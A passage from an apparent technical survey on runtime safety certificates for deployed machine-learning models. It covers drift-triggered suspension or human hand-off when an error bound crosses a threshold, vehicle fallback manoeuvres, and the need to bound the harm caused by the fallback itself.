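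Finally, the operator needs a rule for what to do when the bound crosses the threshold. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a deployed machine-learning model whose inputs may drift. The system compares the model's answers with the correct ones for a random sample of recent cases, then computes an upper bound on the model's average error over that period. While the bound is at or below the threshold, the model keeps running and may receive small corrections. If the bound rises above the threshold, the model stops answering or hands cases to a person, and the system may then retrain it or restore an earlier version. A minimum waiting time between major changes prevents constant switching. In tests on medical images, general images and artificial data, the system had almost no safety violations, at moderate cost. The bound covers only recent errors,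 so it doesn't guarantee that the model will handle the next unusual case correctly.

A rule can also respond to conditions instead of the bound. In *Bounding the Black Box*, a vehicle switches to a minimal-risk manoeuvre when its surroundings leave the range that the certificate covers, for example because of extreme weather. *CENTRY* (2026) notes that research has generally treated monitoring, risk estimation and regulation separately, so few systems link a rising risk estimate to a change in what they may do.

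The fallback needs a harm bound too, whatever triggers the suspension. At the chemical plant where shutting down the machine causes harm with probability 0.012, a rule that stops the machine whenever its bound reaches 0.02 makes the plant more dangerous. A rise in the bound is also no reason to suspend a certificate for the whole policy if the analyst listed the reading in advance and knew that the bound would go to 0.02 whatever the reading showed. An observation that isn't on the list is a better reason to stop, because the model behind the certificate did not include it.
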